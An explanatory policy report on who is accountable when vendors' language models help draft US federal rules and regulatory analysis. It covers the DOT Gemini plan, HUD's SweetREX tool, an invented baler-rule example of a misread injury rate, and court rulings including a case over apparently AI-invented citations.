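# Who answers when a vendor's AI model drafts analysis for public decisions

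## Who is involved when a vendor's model drafts a public decision?

US federal agencies write rules that bind people and companies much as statutes do. For an important rule, the agency also prepares a regulatory analysis, which presents the evidence and reasoning behind the rule, including estimates of its costs and benefits. Agencies have paid private firms to write parts of this material for decades, and some now also draft with large language models, AI systems that produce text from written instructions. Private companies train these models and sell access to them. If an error in a draft survives into the published rule, the agency, the official who signed the rule, the firm that did the analysis and the company that trained the model may all have contributed to it.

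### How an agency makes a rule

A rule starts with a statute, in which Congress often sets a goal and leaves the details to an agency. Under the default procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the agency gives notice of a proposed rule, lets the public comment, and explains the rule it adopts. The act also allows people harmed by the rule to challenge it in court.

Agency staff study the problem and write a proposed rule, which appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The agency explains the proposal to non-experts in a preamble before the legal text. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and sometimes 180 or more if the subject is complex, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013).

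Rules with large effects also go through the White House. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies send "significant" drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), before proposing a rule and again before issuing the final version. If a rule is "economically significant", which generally means an effect of $100 million or more a year, the agency must do a cost-benefit analysis and ensure that the benefits justify the costs. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes OIRA's review as covering both the content of the rule and the quality of that analysis. OMB's guidance on how to do these analyses, Circular A-4, dates from 2003. OMB issued a new version in 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing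 the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

Once the comment period closes, the agency decides. It must base its conclusions on the comments, data, expert opinions and facts it has gathered, not simply on how many comments were for or against. It publishes the final rule with a statement of basis and purpose and its responses to the comments.

A signing official then signs the document. The Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018, revised 2025) requires this person to be a federal employee with authority to act for the agency. The office rejects a document that one person has signed in another's name, though it accepts an autopen. These requirements cover the signing official's identity and authority, but not whether the official has read the analysis.

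After publication, people harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can vacate (cancel) a rule that it finds arbitrary or capricious. To decide this, judges check whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation supported by the administrative record, the documents the agency considered.

### From the model developer to the signature

Outside firms were part of this process well before language models. *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, lists research, regulatory analysis, sorting public comments and even writing first drafts of regulations among the tasks that agencies contract out. Agencies may not legally contract out "inherently governmental functions", the work that federal policy reserves for government employees, which includes determining what a rule contains.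 Helping to develop a rule is close to that limit but allowed, and agencies must supervise such help more closely than ordinary contract work.

The line between supporting a decision and making it is hard to find in practice. A firm that picks the data and assumptions for a cost-benefit analysis has partly determined what the rule can contain, whatever the contract calls the work. Outsiders also can't easily see how much of this work contractors do. Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors?* estimated that from 2001 to 2021 the federal government spent an average of $26 million a year on contracts for regulatory analysis and $13 million a year on cost-benefit studies, spread over about 380 firms. Those sums are probably a small part of the total, because agencies can file the same work under vaguer headings, and no rule requires them to report which parts of a rulemaking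 a contractor did. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter warn that relying on contractors can weaken an agency's reasoning and, over time, its capacity to write rules at all. They also accept that some agencies don't have the staff to do otherwise.

A language model adds at least one company to this chain, and often two.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (the company that trained the model) | Training data, test results, known weaknesses, planned changes | The model, its versions and its retirement date |
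| Reseller or software company that packages the model | The instructions and settings it has added | The product around the model |
| Contractor (the vendor that holds the contract with the agency) | How its analysts used the model and which outputs they checked | The draft it delivers |
| Contracting officer (the government employee who signs and enforces the contract) | What the contract requires | The terms, and the means of enforcing them |
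| Agency staff | The statute, the policy problem, the agency's own data | Whether to accept the draft, and the text of the rule |
| Signing official | Often little beyond the staff's briefing | Whether the rule goes out |

A vendor here is any company that sells AI or AI-assisted work to a government. The term covers both the contractor and the reseller, which are the same firm in a simple software purchase. The model developer may have no contract with the agency.

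The knowledge in the middle column often doesn't reach the other parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this partly to commercial confidentiality, which keeps a known risk within the company that discovered it, and partly to companies that never notice the risks they create. Contracts can make the problem worse. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that flags struggling students, describes a vendor that understands the system's data and targets, an institution that understands its students, and a contract that keeps each from informing the other's decisions. To help public bodies get this information, a coalition that now has more than 600 public-sector members wrote a standard form with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors, but *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) notes that little is known about what information the form produces.

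A company that builds on a language model usually gives it a system prompt, which is text that shapes every answer and that the user does not see. Each organisation in the chain can add its own. According to *Position is Power* (2025), an organisation that notices biased output can't tell whether its own prompt, an earlier one, or the combination caused it. An organisation would have the same difficulty tracing a wrong number.

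Model providers can also change or withdraw a model after a contractor has used it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how language models choose which startups to fund and repeated the test a year later. Of four models from September 2025, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route that the study used. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, in documents that they could edit at will. The study measured bias towards founders and offers little evidence about factual accuracy, but a contractor that wants to rerun the query behind a disputed figure may likewise find that the model is no longer available. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own machines avoids this problem because it decides when the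 model changes.

### Three ways a model gets into the draft

How much of the chain an agency can see depends on how the model came in.

**Staff use a bought model.** An agency buys access to a commercial assistant, with no consulting firm in between, and an employee asks it for a draft, as the Department of Transportation plans to do with Google's Gemini. The employee chooses the question and the source documents, sees the raw answer, and can save the question, documents and answer. The vendor keeps the model version and any hidden instructions.

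When an agency builds a tool on a vendor's model, the agency or its IT contractor writes the system prompt and connects the model to agency files. The agency then controls more of the process, but it also becomes a possible source of errors. A badly worded agency instruction can produce the same bad paragraph as a weakness in the model.

**A consulting firm uses a model in work it delivers.** The agency that ordered the report may never learn that a model wrote part of it, and it doesn't see the prompts or the discarded answers. Federal buying policy is thinnest here. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* excludes "AI used incidentally by a contractor during performance of a contract", which on a natural reading covers an analyst who chooses to use a chatbot for the job.

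### What it means to answer for an error

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the most useful definition for this purpose. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, so an agency that publishes information but can't face any is only transparent, not accountable.

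"Consequences" can range from fines to a ruined reputation, and Bovens mentions redress and reparation only in passing, as something an ombudsman can secure without any power to punish. For errors in public decisions, it helps to ask separately who has to explain the error, who bears a penalty for it, and who repairs the harm. The answers can differ. An agency might withdraw a faulty rule while the firm that supplied the faulty analysis keeps its fee, or it might drop the firm and leave the rule in force.

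An accountability gap is an error that nobody has to explain, nobody has to repair, or nobody is penalised for. Such gaps have long been a worry in organisations where many people contribute to one result, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Facchini argues that buying a model from a provider recreates the problem, because the organisation using the model is responsible for something that someone else changes. A missing penalty may be acceptable, since careful people make honest mistakes. A gap in explanation or repair is much harder to defend, because the error can recur or the harm can go unrepaired.

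### An invented example: one injury rate

In this fictional case, a federal agency wants to require automatic shut-off sensors on industrial balers, the machines that press cardboard and scrap into blocks, and hires a consulting firm to write the cost-benefit analysis. One million people work near balers. The firm estimates that sensors would cost employers $150 million a year and prevent half of all baler injuries. It values each injury avoided at $100,000 but still needs the injury rate.

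An analyst uploads a government survey to an AI assistant and asks for the figure. The survey gives 1.5 injuries a year per 1,000 workers for balers and, one row down, 4.5 for machinery of all kinds. The model returns 4.5, with a correct citation to the survey. The yearly benefit of the rule should be

1,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $75 million,

and the firm's spreadsheet shows $225 million. A rule that costs twice what it gains now appears to clear its costs by $75 million a year.

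Two companies have already shaped that answer. The model developer knows from its own tests that this version sometimes reads the wrong row in scanned tables, but it hasn't told anyone who uses the model. The software company that sells the assistant has instructed the model to keep answers short and leave out caveats, in a prompt that the consulting firm can't see. The analyst pastes the number into the spreadsheet and closes the session without saving it. A manager at the firm checks the spreadsheet's formulas and finds no errors in them.

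The report goes to an agency economist, who could have caught the error in ten minutes by opening the survey. The citation is real and the number is plausible, so the economist spends the week on other assumptions. Other checks take much more work, such as finding out whether the model overlooked a better survey. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should not use a model at all where verifying its work takes as much effort as doing the work. On this view, the economist should have opened the survey. Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, goes further and argues that an official with a duty to give reasons can breach it by letting someone or something else write them, even if a human reviews the result. By that argument, the agency would have had a problem even if the figure had been right.

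The number moves from the report into the preamble. That step can be very short, since consulting firms such as ICF advertise analysis that an agency can place directly in a Federal Register notice, along with help responding to OMB's feedback. An OIRA reviewer asks why the benefits are so high, and the consulting firm drafts a reply that cites the survey again. During the comment period, a trade association objects that its members record far fewer injuries. Agency staff answer that a national survey is more reliable than one industry's own records. That is a reasonable view of the survey, and 4.5 goes into the final rule. The signing official signs the rule after reading a four-page briefing that reports a net benefit of $75 million.

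A year later, a baler manufacturer checks the survey and finds the correct number. The agency gets the questions first because it issued the rule. Its staff can show that the number in the firm's report is wrong, but not how the error happened, because the firm has no record of the session and the developer has since retired that version of the model. Nobody can tell whether the firm's other reports contain similar errors.

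The agency, the official and the developer could each contest a penalty. The agency accepted the report and paid for it, the official relied on staff, and the developer never dealt with the agency. Whether these defences hold depends on the law and the contracts.

Correcting the figure is simpler than changing the rule that relied on it. eCFR's *Preparation and Transmittal of Documents Generally*, the online text of the federal publication rules, requires an agency that submitted a document containing an error to prepare the correction itself. One short notice can change 4.5 to 1.5, but the rule would then rest on an analysis that puts its benefits at half its costs. To amend or repeal the rule, the agency would generally have to go through notice and comment again under the APA. Neither step reimburses employers who have already bought the sensors.

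## How are agencies using vendors' models to write rules?

Federal agencies have used software to sort public comments for years. Contractors used to do this by hand, photocopying comments, clipping them out and sorting the clippings by category, as Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Since 2025, officials in the Trump administration have proposed that models also draft the rules. Most of what the public knows about this comes from leaked slides, anonymous staff and government records that an advocacy group obtained. These sources contain a lot about plans but very little about published rules.

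### The Transportation Department's Gemini plan

In December 2025, more than 100 Department of Transportation employees, including division heads and senior lawyers, watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. In January 2026, ProPublica revealed the plan to use Gemini in writing regulations, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members.

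The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords into Gemini and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member remembered that it lacked the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the only binding part. Because this was a single live demonstration a year ago, the omission is better evidence of what the presenter thought drafting a rule involves than of what today's models can do. Staff recalled the presenter dismissing most of a preamble as "word salad", although the preamble is where the agency gives its reasons.

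In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, with Gemini producing the first version in 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department didn't even need a very good rule: "We want good enough." He also called the department the first agency "fully enabled" to draft rules with AI. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

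The department has gone beyond demonstrations and used AI to draft at least one rule, for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to a staff member briefed on the matter who spoke to ProPublica. The rule was still unpublished in January. ProPublica didn't name it, so readers can't tell from the Federal Register whether it has since come out.

### SweetREX and the plan to cut half of all rules

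The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) instead used a model to decide which existing rules to delete. The tool was built in-house on top of Gemini, and its author was Christopher Sweet, a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. Sweet was then a third-year economics undergraduate, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*. Gizmodo's *DOGE Recruits College Kid to Help Rewrite Housing Regulations With AI*, citing WIRED, reported that he had no government experience.

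In slides dated 1 July 2025, which the Washington Post obtained, DOGE proposed using the tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about 100,000 for elimination, as Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* reported. The administration's deadline for cutting half of all rules was the first anniversary of the president's inauguration. DOGE also claimed in the slides that the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Post's article, which Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025) quotes at length, cites three HUD employees and internal documents in support of the HUD claim, but the CFPB figure is DOGE's own.

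Records obtained by the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward show how HUD staff were to work with the tool. Langmack (2025) emailed spreadsheets of recommendations to the department's offices by late May 2025. Each row listed one section of a regulation and a finding on whether a statute required it. The accompanying instructions treat deletion as "the default case".

A reviewer who agreed with the tool that a section could be deleted selected "AGREE" and had little else to do. A reviewer who wanted to keep the section had to write three or four sentences, ideally explaining why it was essential. Deleting a section that the tool had found necessary took only one sentence. Deletion was therefore the quicker choice, and when a reviewer agreed without comment, the model's reasoning was the only reasoning on file.

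HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and reviewer guides, gives nine criteria for marking a rule. Several are legal, such as whether a rule goes beyond its statute. Others are policy judgements, such as whether its costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits". But DOGE's list of what it fed the model contains only legal authorities, including statutes fetched from the US Code website. Judging by that list, the model would have had little information for weighing costs against benefits beyond the rule's text and what it had learned in training.

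DOGE also intended the tool to write regulatory analysis. It promised drafts that included "basic economic impact" and a more complex version in about a month. In the baler example, the wrong injury rate caused the harm in this part of the rule.

DOGE advertised time savings of more than 90%, but some of the baselines behind that figure are hard to believe. On one slide, DOGE estimated that staff would need ten hours per regulatory section to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments without the tool, and 0.2 hours with it. For a rule with a single section, ten hours would allow about a third of a second per comment. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions "wildly incorrect" because comment review often took weeks, even on rules the department was rushing.

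DOGE left formal control with people. It repeats in its slides that policy and legal teams make every decision, and lawyers were to review and rewrite the drafts before they went to OIRA. But HUD's legal office had lost 39% of its staff by June 2025, according to a Bloomberg report listed in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026).

It is unclear how far HUD went. The spreadsheets were in use by May 2025, but the slides listed comment analysis for August and the drafting of final rules for September. According to Skerry's *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, the White House budget office discussed SweetREX on a video call that August, while the tool was still in development. HUD hasn't told reporters whether it deployed the tool. In November 2025 the government's personnel chief announced that DOGE no longer existed (Sanders 2026), which leaves open who, if anyone, now maintains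 SweetREX.

### Treasury, the EPA and the CDC

For other agencies, the main evidence is the inventory of AI uses that federal agencies must publish. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* notes that Treasury reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents. SweetREX combines the same two reported functions, but there is no public record of how often Treasury has used its tool or on what.

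The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2025 inventory has 82 numbered items. Goldberg (2026) reviewed them in *An Assessment Of EPA’s Progress In Deploying Artificial Intelligence In Regulatory Decision-Making* and judged that adoption is "much more aspirational than real". Only one of the uses closest to rulemaking was in deployment, a machine-learning system that ranks scientific studies for staff to read when the agency revises national air quality standards. One regional office was piloting generative AI to summarise public comments and draft responses. Two other tools, one to pick out the substantive points in comments on proposed rules and one to extract data from pesticide applications, had not been deployed.

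The EPA doesn't classify the regional pilot as "high-impact", the label for uses with serious consequences, because it says the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. That may be right for a summary, but a drafted reply can end up in the published rule.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is also using generative AI to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

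| Use | Arrangement | Vendor named | Furthest stage on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation: drafting proposed rules | Staff use a bought model | Google | One draft aviation rule, unpublished in January 2026 |
| HUD: SweetREX | Tool built on a vendor's model | Google | Recommendations on 1,083 sections |
| CFPB: DOGE's tool | Tool built on a vendor's model | Google | DOGE's claim that it wrote every deregulation |
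| Treasury: finding rules to rescind, drafting documents | Not stated | None | Entry in Treasury's inventory |
| EPA: summarising comments, drafting replies | Not stated | None | Regional pilot |
| EPA: ranking air quality studies | Not stated | None | Deployed |
| CDC: analysing comments | Not stated | None | In use |

None of the accounts of these uses cites a public contract or describes a consulting firm using a model in work it sold to an agency. An agency may not know when a firm does this.

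### Speed, and the staff to check the work

The administration's main argument is that AI saves time. Rules take months or years to write, and DOGE told HUD that automation would free lawyers and policy staff for "high-value work". Supporters also point to Ohio, where Senator Jon Husted, as lieutenant governor, led an effort to trim the state code with an AI tool. He estimates that the tool will save $44 million and 58,000 working hours over a decade. Husted has introduced a federal version, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump’s deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls*.

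Staff cuts are the other reason agencies are using AI. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in August 2025 that AI was "100%" how the administration planned to make up for lost employees, in remarks that the Revolving Door Project collected. The Department of Transportation, which had 57,000 employees, shrank by almost 4,000 between January 2025 and January 2026. ProPublica found from federal data that more than 100 of the lost staff were lawyers.

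Ascher gives the best reply to this in *Some First Principles*, arguing that an agency should use no more of a model's output than it has people to check. By that standard, an agency that has lost its experts should draft less with a model, but the administration plans the opposite. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department had already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after the cuts.

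Other critics worry about competence and influence. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at Transportation, compared the Gemini plan to "having a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. The comparison no longer describes the models well, but it holds up better as a warning about unsupervised drafts. Dan Berkowitz, a former commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, expects opponents of a rule to ask who had input into the model behind it, and whether an industry paid for it. Even Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which favours deregulation, predicts swift legal challenges to the repeals.

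### What the evidence can establish

An inventory entry is good evidence that a tool exists and that the agency has disclosed it, but it doesn't link the tool to a particular rule. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which AI advances the agency's work, so one entry can cover many rulemakings.

Inventories also have gaps. HUD's inventory doesn't list SweetREX. After the Treasury secretary told Congress that AI would improve collections, FedScoop searched the tax agency's inventory for "collections" and found nothing, though the secretary may have been describing a future plan. An employee who asks a chatbot for a paragraph may leave no record. Coglianese's database of more than 3,000 federal AI uses excludes such ad hoc use, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

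Leaked slides show what DOGE wanted and what it told colleagues, but DOGE had strong reasons to exaggerate. Interviews can correct for that, as they did at the Transportation Department, where several people described the same meeting. The claim about the aviation rule, however, rests on one anonymous source. The number of final rules provides a rough outside check. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026) reports that agencies issued 2,441 in 2025, down from 3,248 in 2024. The drop doesn't prove that DOGE's plan stalled, because a single rule can delete many sections, but it is hard to reconcile with a surge in AI-written repeals.

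The most detailed evidence came through records requests. Mintz's *Democracy Forward Files Complaint for AI Transparency in Federal Government* (2025) reports that Democracy Forward sued HUD and the State Department in June 2025 over unanswered requests, then sued HUD again and three other agencies that October. The HUD files contain the instructions to staff but not the whole method. DOGE boasted of more than 8,000 words of prompts, and HUD withheld at least one related slide under the exemption for internal deliberations.

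Future records requests may turn up less. In August 2026, the National Archives advised agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules, according to Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If agencies put rough first drafts in that category, nobody will be able to request the AI exchanges that produced them.

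None of the reporting on these tools identifies a rule published since January 2026 that discloses AI drafting. A person familiar with the HUD files told FedScoop that the Federal Register can't show whether SweetREX led to any rule. An error sometimes reveals that a model was used, as invented citations seemed to in a 2025 health department report, but a wrong number with a real citation would not.

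One way to learn how an agency used AI on a proposed rule is to ask during the comment period. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment that Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, filed on a proposed personnel rule. The group asked whether the agency had used AI, which product it had used and how it had bought it, what the prompts and outputs were, and whether anyone outside the agency had used AI on the rule. Ascher concedes that the Administrative Procedure Act may not require agencies to disclose every such use. But an agency probably must give a reasoned response to a comment that makes the legal case for disclosure, and that response would be part of the public record.

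## Does the agency answer in court for a model's errors?

An agency that dismisses a comment about a suspicious figure may later have to defend that figure in court. Courts have reviewed rules based on bad data, outside experts and computer models for decades, and the same law applies when a language model did some of the work. The agency has to defend the result, whoever drafted it. But judges review the reasons an agency gave and seldom how it arrived at them, so a court can block a policy that relies on invented evidence without learning who or what invented it, as happened in Washington in August 2026.

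### What judges check

The Supreme Court set out the modern form of arbitrary-and-capricious review in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the order in 1981 before it took effect. Officials reasoned that most manufacturers would choose belts that drivers could detach, which made the safety gains uncertain. Insurers sued and won. All nine justices agreed that the department should have considered requiring airbags alone, an option it never discussed, and five thought it had also dismissed automatic belts too quickly.

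Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be the product of expertise. Judges may not substitute their own policy preferences for the agency's. They also may not uphold a rule for a reason the agency did not give, a principle that goes back to SEC v. Chenery (1943).

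An agency can pass the test with weak evidence. In FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project (2021), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relax its media ownership rules despite thin data on their effects, because the commission had been open about the gaps. An agency that cites nonexistent data can't use that defense.

The invented baler rule would probably fail this test, because the agency's explanation contradicts its own survey, and a manufacturer can prove it with one page of that survey. In National Association of Home Builders v. EPA (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to federal rules, said that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on that analysis. The flaw must also matter, because the APA tells judges to consider whether an error did any harm. This one made a loss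 of $75 million a year look like a gain of the same size. If the agency had justified the rule on other grounds and done the analysis only for the White House, the manufacturer would have a harder case, because the executive order that requires the analysis gives nobody a right to sue.

The agency is the defendant because the Administrative Procedure Act allows suits over "agency action", and a private company that supplies analysis takes no such action. The usual remedy is to set aside the rule, which the agency issued. The agency also cannot get out of the case by blaming the supplier, since it adopted the analysis as its own when it published.

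### The teen pregnancy grants

Hennepin County v. HHS concerned conditions on federal grants, but the judge applied the same test he would apply to a rule. Congress gives the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program about $101 million a year, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) distributes. By statute, roughly three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest pays for testing new ones.

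On 23 June 2026, HHS invited grant applications under new terms that required applicants to include abstinence education and teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how the healthy body works. Three days later, it cancelled 53 of 66 existing grants, saying they no longer matched its priorities, according to K-12 Dive. The grants had been due to run until 2028. *Obama Judge Blocks Trump Effort to Redirect Teen Pregnancy Funds* (Lucas, 2026) reported that HHS had told many recipients their teaching materials were medically inaccurate or sexually explicit. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education nonprofit sued in July.

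HHS claimed in the notices that girls who learn body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent". In Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that several of the journal articles cited for this claim appeared not to exist. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, had looked up all seven articles that HHS cited on body literacy and reported the results in a sworn declaration. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) itemised those results.

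Talmor found no trace of two of the articles in any journal. Three others had real authors, but the journals that HHS named had never published the articles. In case HHS had muddled its references, Talmor also checked similarly titled articles that these authors had written elsewhere, but they didn't support the claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, and HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility, and HHS had cited it for the claim about abstinence. The plaintiffs did not challenge the remaining two. HHS could have run the same check before publication with a library database, perhaps in an afternoon.

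HHS mostly argued that the court should not hear the case. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it contended that dividing the money was within its discretion and that a notice inviting applications was not a final decision. On the policy itself, HHS asked for deference and promised that a full review would show it had considered the available evidence. It did not mention the citations in that part of the argument, as the plaintiffs pointed out in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

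In his 19 August ruling, Judge Christopher Cooper called it remarkable that HHS had cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which he described as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern and did not find as a fact that anyone had used AI. The inference is reasonable, because real authors attached to almost-right titles in the wrong journals are typical of references a language model writes from memory, and HHS offered no other explanation. But careless people also cite articles to the wrong journal, so the two articles that don't exist are better evidence of AI than the three in the wrong journals.

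Neither Cooper's remark nor the coverage of the ruling identifies a model, vendor or contractor. HHS did not answer the Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). The citations could have come from an employee using a chatbot, a contractor, or an outside group that sent HHS draft language.

*Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the new policy until Cooper makes a final ruling. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) overstates the ruling, because the one-page order doesn't mention AI or citations. However, Cooper declined to reinstate the plaintiffs' cancelled grants, since claims over them may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes about money the government owes.

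On 2 September the plaintiffs asked the court to hold the programme's funds, and they filed their last brief on that motion two weeks later, according to Georgetown Law's docket. In October the county's lawyers alleged that the government had illegally awarded programme money to a contractor with links to Trump, out of public view and unusually quickly (Fitzgerald 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

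### How much the invented citations mattered

The policy would probably have failed even without the false citations. The remark about AI comes on page 46 of a 61-page opinion, and Cooper had other reasons to think the policy unlawful. The most important was that Congress had reserved the grants for proven programmes. HHS required recipients to teach body literacy, yet admitted in its own notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. Seven genuine articles on related topics wouldn't have solved this problem, because recipients couldn't have repeated a proven body literacy programme if none existed.

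Cooper also wondered how anyone could teach pregnancy prevention under a notice that seemed to forbid discussing teenage sex. He accepted that HHS could hold its own views on teen pregnancy, but thought it was wrong to impose conditions that Congress had not intended or that the agency had not explained. The citations made the lack of explanation worse, because HHS had offered them as support for its claim about abstinence.

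The case is therefore weaker authority on AI errors than the headlines suggest. It is a preliminary ruling by one district judge, which other judges need not follow. It also doesn't settle what happens when a sound policy has a few invented footnotes. A judge might well find them harmless if the remaining evidence was strong enough.

Crosscheck points out that the citations appear exactly where the law required evidence and HHS had none, which it takes as a sign that somebody deliberately made up the research they needed. That is possible, but the position of the citations is poor evidence of intent, because a model asked to find support for a claim is most likely to invent sources where real ones are scarce, even if the person asking is honest.

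HHS had faced a similar problem in May 2025, when the administration published the "Make America Healthy Again" report, a broad assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The Washington Post found at least 21 dead links among the first version's 522 scientific footnotes, along with several studies that did not exist and references that appeared to come from AI. HHS corrected the report and said that its substance was unchanged. It made the correction out of embarrassment, without a court order. A report that binds nobody is usually not a final agency action, so nobody can ask a judge to set it aside, even if its citations are false.

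### What older cases say about outside models

Judges have said more about numerical models, which agencies have used for decades. In Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a rule that raised truck drivers' daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had justified the change with a model of crash risk. The agency changed the model's method after the comment period, so the public first saw it with the final rule, and did not explain some critical steps, such as how it treated crashes late in a very long drive. The court threw out the 11-hour limit, along with a provision that let drivers restart their weekly count of hours after 34 hours off.

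An agency must therefore show the public, while people can still object, how it reached a number that matters. This requirement applies whatever technology the agency uses. If an agency used a language model to classify thousands of accident reports and based a benefit estimate on the totals, its instructions to the model would also be part of the method it must show.

In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2001), the same court reviewed pollution limits that the EPA had based on forecasts of how much power plants would run in 2007. The forecasts came from the Integrated Planning Model, which the consulting firm ICF had developed. The court had no objection to the model in general, but it sent the growth figures back to the EPA because plants in some states had already passed the 2007 forecast by 1998 and the agency had not explained why its figures were still sound. The EPA kept the figures and explained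 them better. The states and companies sued again, and the EPA won in 2004.

Agencies may rely on a contractor's model if their own staff can defend its assumptions and explain results that look wrong. This is hard for an agency that has lost its modellers, but the agency doesn't need to have built the model.

In US Telecom Association v. FCC (2004), the FCC had let state regulators make much of the decision about when local phone companies must share parts of their networks with competitors. The court held that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff but not to outsiders, public or private, unless Congress has allowed it. The judges warned that when an agency delegates to outsiders, "lines of accountability may blur". An agency may still get facts and advice from outsiders, as long as it doesn't merely rubber-stamp the advice.

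The rubber-stamp point is the best legal support for Dooling's argument that officials can't delegate the job of giving reasons. HUD reviewers could select "AGREE" beside a recommendation from SweetREX. If they did so for hundreds of sections without reading them, a challenger could argue that the real decision was made outside the agency. But US Telecom was about delegating power to another institution. A model is not a legal entity, and an agency that runs one looks more like it is using software than deferring to another authority. The argument would be stronger if the agency had relied on a consulting firm, or if a vendor's hidden instructions had determined which rules to keep. Cooper did not need to consider the argument in the HHS case.

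### Can an agency explain what it cannot inspect?

Some critics would treat any reliance on a language model as a failure of explanation. They argue that a court requires a reasoned path from the evidence to the decision. The agency can't see the model's training data or hidden instructions, and even the developer can't fully explain why the model gave one answer and not another. On their view, if the model supplied a step in the path, the agency can't explain that step, and the decision is arbitrary.

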